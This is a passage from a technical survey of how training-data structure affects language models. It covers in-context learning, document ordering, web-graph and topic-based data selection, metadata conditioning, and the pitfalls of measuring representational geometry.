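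There is little evidence that language models lose in-context learning during ordinary pretraining. Singh and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had documented such a loss, and suggested that the many rare words in text delay it. New names also keep appearing in real text, whereas the experiments reused the same characters for millions of sequences. Narrow training after pretraining is a more direct risk. When Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to memorise particular data, its ability to learn from context declined.

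*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) replaces burstiness with two quantities that researchers can measure in text: how often a token returns after appearing earlier in the context, and how often the same token follows it again. In the ferry passage, "Marta" returns three times, and "Quill" follows every time. Both quantities increase with the length of the context. Induction heads were absent or very weak with contexts of 32 tokens, which suggests that both quantities must pass a threshold, perhaps between 0.1 and 0.2, that such short contexts don't reach. Longer contexts contain more repetition, but the experiments on recall show that they also make matches harder to find.

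Repetition alone may also teach a model to copy labels indiscriminately. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends burstiness to real language tasks by measuring how similar the examples in the context are to the question. It finds that some examples also need to be more similar to the question than others, so that the model learns which ones to use. The second character in the original bursty sequences served a similar purpose.

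*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-context learning doesn't require a special property of the data such as burstiness. If each document comes from one of several sources with different statistics, the first part of a document gives information about its source, and a model lowers its loss by using it. Some in-context learning is therefore unsurprising, and burstiness is one of many ways earlier text can be informative. The argument mainly concerns prompts that resemble the training data, so it applies less to new tasks.

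### Repeated templates

Ordinary text often contains phrases with similar forms, though it rarely contains lists of questions and answers like those in a prompt. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two similar phrases from the same passage, "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". The paper defines a **parallel structure** as two phrases in one context window that follow the same distribution, as if both were examples of one small task.

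To find such pairs, they trained GPT-2 small on the last token of the first phrase for one step of gradient descent, and measured how much this improved its prediction of the last token of the second. If $w$ and $w'$ are the weights before and after the step, and $c$ is the text before the second phrase's last token $x$, the score is

$$\log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w).$$

Scoring every pair would take too long, so the team trained on 128 earlier tokens at once. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact ones.

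They then replaced the last token of the second phrase in the highest-scoring pairs with a random token and continued training four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion parameters) on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the input, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table gives the average fall in accuracy above chance, relative to models that continued training on unaltered text.

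| Tokens replaced in the training text | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parallel structures | 51.1% |
| Parallel structures, except repeated word sequences | 37.9% |
| Other tokens that depend on distant text | 17.5% |
| The same number of random tokens | 1.5% |

Exact repetition is therefore only part of what matters. Even on the copying task, accuracy fell by 82 per cent when the team disrupted only parallel structures other than repeated word sequences. The models hadn't lost the ability to do the tasks, because after fine-tuning on 128 examples they did about as well as models trained on text with random replacements.

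The experiment doesn't show that a model needs parallel structures to develop in-context learning. The GPT-2 models already had the ability, and the altered text taught them that an earlier phrase is a poor predictor of a later one. Removing the phrases, or ignoring them in the loss, might have done less damage. The proportional effect also shrank with model size. Accuracy above chance fell by about 71 per cent in the smallest model (from 17.3 to 5.1 points) and by 38 per cent in the largest (from 38.7 to 24.0).

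The two phrases in a parallel structure were 343 tokens apart on average, so a model needs a fairly long context to benefit from such structures. But a long context contains more useful repetition only if its parts are related.

### Related documents side by side

Most web documents are shorter than a language model's context window, so developers usually fill each window with several documents in random order. The earlier documents then don't help the model predict the later ones. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min et al., 2023) instead placed related documents next to each other and changed nothing else about training.

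They first built a graph of 235 million web documents by computing a vector for each one and linking it to the ten documents with the most similar vectors. They then looked for a path that visits every document once and passes between similar documents as often as possible. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which nobody can solve exactly at this size, so they used a simple approximation. The path starts at a document with the fewest neighbours and moves each time to the most similar neighbour it hasn't visited. When no such neighbour is left, it jumps to another document with few neighbours. These documents come first because they are the most likely to have no unvisited neighbours left later. Finally, they cut the path into windows of 8,192 tokens.

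Building the graph and the path took less than a day. Training the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, took nine days on 128 processors. The table compares this model with one trained on the same documents in random order.

| Test | Random order | Related documents together |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, 32 examples in the prompt | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.6 | 43.2 |
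| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| Questions whose passage contradicts learned facts | 39.6 | 45.8 |

As the experiments with characters would suggest, the model became better at using its context but no better at recalling facts. Recall fell by only 1.3 points on one test and did not change on the other. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage in the prompt. The higher score is therefore an advantage only if the passage can be trusted, because a model that follows its context more closely will also repeat more of the errors in it.

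Visiting each document only once was important. A simpler method puts every document in a window with its nearest neighbours, so documents that are near many others appear in many windows. A model trained this way averaged 61.8 on text classification, worse than a model trained on documents in random order, probably because it saw fewer different documents and overfitted to the repeated ones.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, perplexity (a score for next-token prediction where lower is better) was 8.2 with random order, 7.9 with documents grouped into broad clusters, and 7.3 with the path through similar documents. Leaving near-duplicates in the corpus raised perplexity on the same path to 8.3, which cancelled the whole gain. A model can predict a near-duplicate by copying the document before it, so it learns little from the second text.

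## Link structure and topic clusters in web corpora

Placing related documents side by side changes their order but not which documents a model reads. Developers can also choose the documents themselves. On web text this choice replaces the cleaner experiments of earlier sections, because nobody can rewire the links between real websites while keeping their pages the same. Researchers instead select pages by their position in a graph or by their subject, train a model on the selection, and compare its test scores with those of a model trained on a random sample.

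### Scoring websites by their links

*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested whether a website's position on the web affects what a model learns from its text. The method, WebGraphMix, uses a graph from Common Crawl, a foundation that collects web pages. The graph's nodes are 13.9 million hosts, such as en.wikipedia.org, and its edges are 439.6 million links from one host to another. The team expected text from central hosts to contain widely reusable patterns and text from peripheral hosts to contain specialised facts.

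They scored hosts by betweenness and Katz centrality, two of the measures from the six-node example. If $n_{st}$ shortest paths lead from host $s$ to host $t$, and $n_{st}(v)$ of them pass through host $v$, the betweenness of $v$ is

$$B(v) = \sum_{s,\,t\,\neq\,v}\frac{n_{st}(v)}{n_{st}} .$$

A pair of hosts therefore adds at most 1 to the score, however many shortest paths connect it. The Katz centrality of host $i$ is

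$$c_K(i) = \eta\sum_j A_{ij}\,c_K(j) + \tau .$$

Every host gets the constant $\tau$ plus $\eta$ times the sum of the scores of the hosts it is connected to. $\eta$ must be less than $1/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, or the scores would grow without limit. Betweenness and Katz scores can differ a lot. In the six-node graph, *salt* and *harbour* have betweenness scores of 6 and 0, but their Katz scores are 2.14 and 1.79 with $\eta=0.2$ and $\tau=1$.

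Facebook, Google and YouTube have the highest betweenness on the web graph, and the English Wikipedia ranks tenth. A central host isn't necessarily reputable: toptohigh.com and articlement.com, whose sample pages discuss business marketing and promote a car service from Denver to Vail, rank fifth and seventh. A Stockholm producer of dance films and a site with the rules of a local raffle are among the lowest. Each page gets its host's score, so all Wikipedia articles count as equally central.

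The team selected pages from a cleaned collection of about 200 billion tokens. They trained models with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens and models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, changing only the selection of pages. Some selections contained only the most central or most peripheral pages, and others combined the two in different proportions. The team then evaluated the models on 23 tests from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a framework for comparing training sets.

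### Results for central and peripheral hosts

With randomly selected pages, the larger model averaged 39.8 per cent. An equal mix of central and peripheral pages, ranked by betweenness, raised the average to 41.4 per cent. Selecting pages by a quality score alone gave 42.3 per cent, and combining the two methods gave 43.8 per cent.

The table shows how selections from only one end of the ranking changed the larger model's scores, in percentage points relative to random selection.

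| Selected hosts | Commonsense | Comprehension | Knowledge | Symbolic reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, betweenness | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Peripheral, betweenness | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Central, Katz | −1.2 | −2.4 | +0.2 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| Peripheral, Katz | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Badoni and colleagues conclude that central hosts mainly help symbolic reasoning, while peripheral hosts help factual and commonsense knowledge. The evidence on facts is fairly good for Katz centrality, since the model trained on peripheral hosts improved on all five tests of science and general knowledge. It is weaker for betweenness, where almost half of the 1.2-point gain comes from law-school admission questions that test analytical reasoning but count as knowledge in this benchmark. The clearest contrast is on *Jeopardy* trivia, where models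 trained on peripheral hosts scored more than four points higher than those trained on central hosts, whichever centrality measure the team used.

The effect on reasoning is weaker than it looks. Peripheral hosts helped almost as much as central ones, so reasoning shows little of the expected difference between them. The individual results for random selection also average 19.6 across the four reasoning tests, not the 19.0 given in the summary. This reduces the gain for Katz-central hosts from 1.4 points to about 0.8, and the other three gains by the same amount. The loss in comprehension is more consistent, since the model trained on Katz-central hosts did worse on all four comprehension tests.

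### Noise, scale and the choice of measure

The paper reports one result for each selection, with no error bars or repeat runs with different random seeds. This matters because scores on some tests are very unstable. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the larger model scored 24.1 per cent after training on random pages, less than the smaller model's 26.8. The larger model's scores after training on other selections ranged from 20.1 to 38.2 per cent. CommonsenseQA, the law-school questions and a test of matching brackets together account for more than half of the equal mix's 1.6-point gain. The average gain on the other 20 tests is 0.8 points.

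At the smaller scale, the best mix scored only 0.1 points above random selection. The team suggests that small models have too little capacity to benefit from both kinds of text, and that the gain may grow further with size. But the best mix also differed between the two scales. The equal betweenness mix, which was best at the larger scale, scored a point below random selection at the smaller one (31.5 against 32.5). The best mix at the smaller scale, which took a quarter of its pages from Katz-central hosts, scored slightly below random selection at the larger one. Picking the best of several mixes would also produce this pattern if the differences were partly noise.

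As the share of central pages increases from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, the betweenness averages at the larger scale rise and then fall (40.0, 40.5, 41.4, 41.0 and 39.4). The averages for Katz centrality are less regular (40.5, 39.5, 40.8, 41.0 and 39.2). Both sets of results suggest that a mix is better than central pages alone. However, a random sample is also a mix, and it differs mainly by including hosts of middling centrality. The team didn't test a selection made up only of those hosts.

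Selection by PageRank gave no gain in either of two studies. *DataComp-LM* divided web text into five equal groups by PageRank and trained a model on each. On an earlier scoring scale, these models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, with no trend across the groups, while a model trained on a sample from all five scored 27.8. Badoni and colleagues used a close substitute for PageRank and got 39.6 per cent, against 39.8 for random selection. But their PageRank test used only the most central pages, and central pages chosen by betweenness or Katz centrality also did worse than random ones. The study doesn't report an equal mix based on PageRank, so it doesn't show that betweenness contains useful information that PageRank lacks.

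### What the quality score adds

The quality score comes from a simple text classifier. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from synthetic instructions and responses and from highly rated answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The score therefore favours pages that resemble questions and answers, which is also the format of many benchmarks.

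Badoni and colleagues argue that centrality and quality are largely independent, because all 18 combinations they tried beat the quality score alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But all 18 comparisons use the same quality-only run, which did unusually badly on two tests. It scored 50.8 per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the model trained on random pages scored 58.0. On CommonsenseQA it scored only 21.9 per cent. These two tests account for more than 60 per cent of the best combination's advantage.

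The formula for combining the scores raises a further doubt. Let $c$ be a page's centrality and $q$ its quality. The team subtracts the highest value from each score, takes the exponential, and multiplies the results when choosing central pages:

$$e^{\,c-c_{\max}}\cdot e^{\,q-q_{\max}} = e^{\,c+q-c_{\max}-q_{\max}} .$$

This ranks pages by $c+q$. To choose peripheral pages, the team divides and takes the lowest results, which ranks pages by $q-c$. Facebook has a betweenness of 0.198, the tenth-ranked host has 0.025, and most hosts lie between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-5}$. Unless quality scores differ by similarly small amounts, $c$ barely affects either ranking, and both halves of the mix consist of pages with high quality scores. The team's code may differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, the increase from 42.3 to 43.8 per cent is poor evidence that links add anything beyond quality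 scores.

### Topics and formats

Central and peripheral hosts also differ in their subjects, writing style, length and language. The team notes that central hosts tend to be large platforms with mostly English text. A gain from changing the mix of hosts could therefore come from the change in genres.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) change that mix directly in *Organize the Web*. Their method, WebOrganizer, assigns every page one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial. The team developed the categories by repeatedly checking how a large language model applied them to sample pages. They then trained a small classifier on that model's labels and used it to label 200 billion tokens of web text. Topic and format were nearly independent, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no shared information and 1 means that either label determines the other.

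To find good proportions, they trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on a different mix. They fitted a regression model to predict the loss on two tests from the proportions of the mix, then looked for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. They searched separately for topics and for formats, then multiplied the two sets of proportions to get a share for each of the 576 topic-format pairs.

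The table gives average scores on nine tests for models with a billion parameters trained on 29 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a filter that selects pages with high educational value, and DCLM-fastText is the quality score that WebGraphMix also used.

| Selection | Without a filter | With FineWeb-Edu | With DCLM-fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Adjusted topics | 53.7 | – | – |
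| Adjusted formats | 53.4 | – | – |
| Adjusted topics and formats | 54.6 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

The best mix of training text depends partly on the target test. For MMLU, the search heavily favoured science and technology, along with academic writing. For HellaSwag, it favoured hobbies, fashion and tutorials. However, the combined mix also improved scores on tests that the search hadn't used.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They recorded the share of each topic and format among the pages that a filter selected, then drew random pages in the same proportions, ignoring the filter's scores. This recovered 84 per cent of the gain on the nine tests for FineWeb-Edu but only 35 per cent for DCLM-fastText, so DCLM-fastText must mostly pick out better pages within each topic and format.

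The same control would help to interpret WebGraphMix. If random pages with the same topics and formats as the central–peripheral mix gave the same improvement, the links would matter only as a rough guide to topic and format. Badoni and colleagues don't report this comparison, though it would need little new work because they took their pages from the collection that WebOrganizer had already labelled. They did train a model on the WebOrganizer mix, and it averaged 42.1 per cent on their 23 tests, compared with 41.4 per cent for the link-based mix. WebGraphMix's main practical advantage is that it needs little computation. The Katz scores took less than three hours on one graphics processor and the betweenness scores less than six hours on four, and there are no small models to train.

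### Clusters without labels

An algorithm can also group similar pages. An embedding model turns each page into a vector, and k-means, a standard clustering method, divides the vectors into groups around central points. These groups resemble communities in a document graph whose edges represent similar content instead of hyperlinks. Wettig and colleagues made 24 such clusters and found that they overlap much more with topic (0.46) than with format (0.13). These figures hardly changed with 576 clusters. Adjusting the proportions of the 24 clusters gave an average score of 53.2, slightly lower than adjusting the proportions of topics or formats.

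In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 clusters. They removed those with low average quality, which left 240, and merged neighbouring clusters into about 20 larger ones (the paper gives both 16 and 21). To find good proportions, they trained small models on 64 mixes and fitted a regression model to the results. They used its predictions to choose another 32 mixes, then repeated the process with 16 more, so that later trials concentrated on promising mixes.

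They tested the final mix by using it to further train models that had already been trained on 10 trillion tokens. After another 40 billion tokens, the billion-parameter model averaged 60.4 per cent on six tests, compared with 57.9 for random selection and 59.4 for a mix found in a single round of search. The search had used validation questions from three of the six tests. The gain over random selection was about 2.5 points on those three and 2.4 on the others, so the mix also helped on tests the search hadn't used. However, one of these is a harder version of a test the search did use, with questions from the same source.

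The exact boundaries of the clusters mattered little. Starting with anywhere from 48 to 2,000 clusters gave averages between 59.9 and 60.4, and merging them into 15 or 30 groups made a similarly small difference. Doubling the number of trial mixes helped more, raising the average to 61.1. This suggests that a rough grouping by content is enough if the search finds good proportions for the groups. Most of the weight went to four clusters, but the team had deliberately favoured mixes with few clusters. For a model trained from scratch, the search produced a more even mix, which the team thinks is because a new model needs broader coverage.

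### Training with source addresses

A model can also learn which pages belong together without changing which pages it is trained on. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the host's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The model didn't have to predict the address. It read plain documents for the last 10 per cent, because a model trained only with addresses did badly when tested without them, averaging 50.3 per cent on ten tests.

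With this method, called MeCo, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent across ten tests, against 55.7 per cent with standard training. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. Two of the tests accounted for 85 per cent of the gain, and scores fell on three. But the average also rose by between 0.2 and 1.1 points on two other web collections and at all four model sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

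The team then varied the label to find out which part of it the model needs:

| Label in front of each document | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the address only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Address for the most common 0.2% of hosts, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Host address | 56.7 |
| Random string for each host | 56.7 |
| Full page address | 56.8 |

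Replacing each host's name with a random string didn't reduce the gain, so the model only needs a marker of which documents share a source. Grouping can also help without a web graph, because the random strings contain no information about links between hosts. The topic labels worked about as well, so the groups don't have to be websites.

Small differences in this table may be noise, since the team trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of standard training with three different sets of text, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.1. Full repeats would probably vary more, because these three runs shared the first nine tenths of training. It is also hard to explain why the ending of the address gave half of the gain, since it contains very little information about a page. A test with randomly assigned document labels would show how much of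 the benefit comes from grouping, but the team doesn't report one.

The meaning of a web address in a prompt matters. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that suited each of the ten tests also raised the model's average to 57.2, but hardly affected a model trained in the standard way. The MeCo model had therefore learned to associate addresses, and probably words within them, with kinds of text.

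This fits the earlier argument that a model predicts a document better once it has inferred what kind of source the document comes from, since an address supplies that information before the first word. The argument doesn't explain why a model trained with addresses is still better when they are removed. The loss on plain text doesn't explain it either, because it was about the same whether or not the training data included addresses.

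Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, which would amount to adjusting the data mix internally. Or the labels may help it form more structured representations of the corpus, even if it doesn't learn which sources are useful. Either could raise test scores, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. None of these studies compared the embeddings or activations of models trained on different selections or labels, so their benchmark gains show that the models' capabilities changed but don't show which representations changed.

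## Measuring the effect of data structure

The web studies changed the training text but measured only test scores. To find out whether a structure in the text shapes a model's representations, researchers need to measure the structure in the data and the geometry in the model, compare the two, and then change the data to see whether the geometry changes too. Many studies stop after the comparison. Each measurement can also be misleading in a different way.

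### Structure in the data

**Modularity**, the usual score for communities, compares the share of edges inside groups with the share expected if the edges were random but every node kept its degree. With $m$ edges in total, $L_c$ of them inside group $c$, and $K_c$ for the sum of the degrees in that group,

$$Q = \sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

In the graph of two triangles, the sea and kitchen words score $6/7-1/2\approx0.36$. After the rewiring that kept every word's degree, the same groups score 0.07. But the rewired graph can still reach 0.12, with *harbour* and *oven* in one group and the other four words in another. An algorithm that searches for communities will find some in almost any graph, so the score of the groups it finds means little unless it is compared with the scores from rewired copies.

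Modularity can also miss small communities in a large graph. Merging two groups that share one edge raises $Q$ whenever the product of their total degrees is below $2m$. For the two triangles, that product is 49. If they were a disconnected part of a larger graph with at least 25 edges in total, the grouping with the highest $Q$ would have all six words in one group.

Spectral measures don't require a choice of groups. The second eigenvalue of the Laplacian is close to zero when a graph almost falls into two parts. It depends heavily on how the researcher built the graph, though. One common method, which *Graph Memory* (2026) describes, links any two items whose distance is below a threshold. Place the six words on a line at 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, as the earlier eigenvector does, and vary only the threshold:

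| Threshold | Edges | Second eigenvalue | Modularity, sea against kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1.6 | 11 | 2 | 0.05 |

The communities go from completely separate to barely detectable, even though the words haven't moved. Building a co-occurrence graph involves similar choices, such as the window length and the minimum count for an edge. Barkeshli and colleagues used a minimum that removed about three quarters of the distinct pairs in their web text. A result is weak if it holds for only one of several reasonable graphs.

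### Geometry in the model

**Representational similarity analysis** lists the distances between all pairs of items in a model and correlates them with another list of distances between the same items. Papadimitriou and Prince compared word vectors with human ratings in this way. The two lists can come from spaces with different numbers of dimensions, or from a graph.

Suppose model A gives the sea words the coordinate 1 and the kitchen words −1, while model B gives *harbour*, *salt* and *oven* 1 and the rest −1. Across the 15 pairs of words, the correlation between the distance separating their coordinates and the number of steps between them in the two-triangle graph is 0.78 for A and −0.20 for B. A scores high even though it gives *harbour* and *tide* the same coordinate. Because each word appears in five pairs, the pairs aren't independent, so a significance test has to shuffle the words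 rather than the pairs.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares two sets of vectors for the same items, for example from models trained on the original and the rewired text. If $X$ and $Y$ have one row per item and each column averages to zero, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. Strong patterns count for far more than weak ones. If two models share one pattern with variance 10 and each has five patterns with variance 1 that the other lacks, their CKA is $100/105\approx0.95$, although most of their patterns differ. The score also fails when there are few items. Two sets of random vectors with 768 entries for six words have a CKA of about 0.99, because random vectors are all nearly at right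 angles to each other and the two sets therefore look alike. That is a serious problem for studies of seven days or twelve months.

The **Dirichlet energy** measures how far apart linked items are:

$$E = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

In model A, only the edge between *salt* and *pepper* joins words with different values, so the energy is $2^2=4$. In model B, five edges do, so the energy is 20. But if B's vectors were a tenth as long, its energy would be 0.2, lower than A's, and it would be zero if all the words had the same vector. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis of Llama with standardised activations to exclude this trivial solution, and got similar but noisier results.

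Dividing the energy by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, measured after subtracting their mean, removes the effect of scale. A then scores 0.67 and B scores 3.3. These scores are hard to interpret without reference values. The lowest possible score is the second eigenvalue of the Laplacian, 0.44, and randomly assigning the words to either model's vectors gives 2.8 on average. Papers also define the measure differently. Park and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, as does *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), which follows their method. *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a normalised Laplacian and divides by the number of nodes, and cautions that its values describe runs under one fixed protocol.

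Even with a fixed protocol, a model that has stored the graph can have a high energy. The models that memorised graphs predicted the links correctly, but their zigzag embeddings place some neighbours on opposite sides, which raises the energy.

These three measures need a graph or a second set of vectors to compare with. Sparse autoencoders don't, so they can find properties that nobody thought to test. However, they return a list of features without showing how those features are arranged. Engels and colleagues found the rings of days and months only after grouping the features that point in similar directions. The list also changes with the number of features the autoencoder may use.

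**Persistent homology** detects loops and separate pieces in a set of points. It links all points closer than some distance, fills in every triangle whose corners are all linked, and records which loops appear and disappear as the distance grows. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop at a distance of 0.52 that lasts until 1.73, which is long enough that it is unlikely to be noise. The method ignores labels, so it gives the same result if the months are on the circle in the wrong order. One stray point, such as Gemma's vector for "May", can also hide a ring. If "May" lay exactly at the centre, April and June would link only at a distance of 1. The centre would link to every other month at that same distance, so the loop would be filled in as soon as it formed and the method would find no lasting loop.

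### Structure that comes from the method

Principal component analysis produces waves from almost any smooth data. In 2023, Shinn named these waves **phantom oscillations**. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that they appear when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or when copies of one signal are shifted relative to each other. They show three datasets, one of them a single line in the shape of a dinosaur, that have the same principal components.

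The simplest case is a random walk, in which each year's vector is the previous year's vector plus a small random step in a space with many dimensions. The only structure is that neighbouring years are close together. With enough steps and dimensions, the first principal component is half a wave from one end of the timeline to the other and accounts for about 61 per cent of the variance. The second is a full wave and accounts for about 15 per cent. Plotted against each other, the two components form an open horseshoe, much like the one for real years.

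*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) has this problem in its plots of how models change during training. Random drift can produce a turning point in such a plot, so the paper treats one trend as meaningful only because it matched the loss on unfamiliar inputs. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) says that phantom oscillations usually have a different frequency in each component, with slower waves explaining more variance. It argues that its model's vectors for the number of protons in an atomic nucleus don't fit this pattern, because their first two components separate even numbers from odd ones, which smoothness alone would not produce.

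That test is inconclusive for timelines, because the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts the same signs. When co-occurrence falls very slowly with distance, their formula even gives the variances of the random walk. The result also extends beyond text. In physics, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) linked principal components to Fourier transforms for systems that look the same after a shift. The waves in the year vectors are real, but by themselves they show little beyond the similarity of neighbouring years' vectors.

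Two-dimensional maps can also show clusters that don't exist in the data. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of near neighbours and rescales distances separately in each region, so an area of continuous data that is sparse by chance can appear as a gap in the map. Changing the number of neighbours may move the gap. A useful control is to map random points with the same means and covariances as the real vectors. If the random points form similar clusters, the original map is not evidence that the real vectors are clustered.

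High dimensionality itself produces hubs, as Radovanović and colleagues described in 2010. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates the cause with random points in 300 dimensions, where most distances between points are around 25 and none is below 20. When distances are this similar, a point slightly closer to the centre becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it is not meaningfully similar to any of them. A nearest-neighbour graph built from a model's vectors can therefore have hubs that don't exist in the training data.

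Nielsen and colleagues counted how often each point is among the 10 nearest neighbours of another, and looked for hubs, which are neighbours of very many points. They tested five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50,000 short contexts from each of three text collections. When they treated the 10 most likely next tokens as a context's neighbours, every model had at least one hub that was a neighbour of more than 10,000 contexts. These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. For Pythia, how often a hub was a neighbour had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in the same collection, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. Predictions of hubs were also right more often (39 against 28 per cent), so these hubs reflect the text. When the team used ordinary distance to compare contexts with each other, or vocabulary vectors with each other,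 they generally found meaningless hubs. Interpreting a word's neighbours in such comparisons therefore requires correcting for hubs first.

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, counts a successful probe as some evidence that a model encodes a property, but a model can encode a property without using it, as the prompted grids showed. A probe can also overfit, so researchers should at least test it on new words. Fitting the same probe to shuffled labels shows how much it can learn by memorising, and fitting it to an untrained model shows how much of its accuracy comes from the input and the architecture. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to change the activations.

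### Changing the data

Degree-preserving rewiring is the cleanest way to change a graph because it leaves word frequencies and the number of links unchanged. Any difference between the trained models must then come from how the links are arranged, though it may still be unclear which part of the arrangement matters. Rewiring the two triangles removed the communities, but it also removed every triangle and changed the shortest paths. Rewiring only the links within groups would keep the communities and change the rest of the arrangement.

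Researchers shuffle natural text because they can't change its structure and keep it readable. Sinha and colleagues compared text whose words were shuffled within sentences with text whose words were redrawn at random, to isolate the effect of words appearing in the same sentence. When studying facts, researchers have to match both how often each entity appears and how often the two names in a fact appear together.

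Two models trained on the same text also differ, because they start from different random values and read the text in a different order. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured this difference in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It compared the predictions of five copies of each size, trained with different random seeds, for 4,662 tokens. The copies became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, while learning word frequencies. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling. After that, copies of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but copies of the smallest models ended about as different as they had been at the start.

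For infrequent tokens, the copies' predictions ended up further apart than before training. Researchers studying rare words or small communities therefore need several seeds for each version of the text, or they may mistake this variation for an effect of the data. The vectors were not measured and could vary more or less than the predictions.

Held-out links test whether a model's geometry goes beyond the pairs in the text. Suppose the training data leave out the edge between *harbour* and *tide*, along with any reversed or reworded versions of it. The two words still share the neighbour *salt*, so a model that has learned the community should place them closer together than other unlinked words with the same degrees. If the model recovers the held-out link on the original graph but not on the rewired one, that is good evidence that the surrounding structure caused the recovery.

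The designs below run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Design | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| A plot of one trained model | The vectors may have a shape worth testing |
| A score against the graph, compared with shuffled words | The vectors match the graph better than chance |
| A geometry calculated in advance from the corpus | A particular statistic could explain the match |
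| Retraining on altered text with several seeds | The altered property affects the geometry |
| The same, plus changes to the activations | The data shape the geometry, and the model uses it |

Changing the activations of a single model, as in the experiments with rings of days, shows that the model uses a geometry but not where that geometry came from. These experiments also need a control, such as an equally large change in an unrelated direction. The month test doesn't quite qualify for the fourth row, because it altered counts and recomputed the vectors without training a language model. In the bag-of-words experiments the true features were known, but the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct their inputs. The web selection experiments retrained models, but they altered many properties of the text at once and didn't measure the geometry.

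### Susceptibility clusters in Pythia-14M

Retraining on altered text is expensive, and it requires a guess about which structure matters. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, instead estimated how a finished model would respond to a tiny change in its data. They studied Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. The change gives slightly more weight to one token $y$ after one context $x$. They sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones by taking noisy gradient steps, and computed for each attention head $C$

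$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $\phi_C(w)$ is a quantity measured on the head, $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on this token and $L(w)$ is the average loss. The result, called a **susceptibility**, is far from zero if changes in the head accompany changes in the loss on this token in particular. Each token in context therefore has a vector of susceptibilities, one per head.

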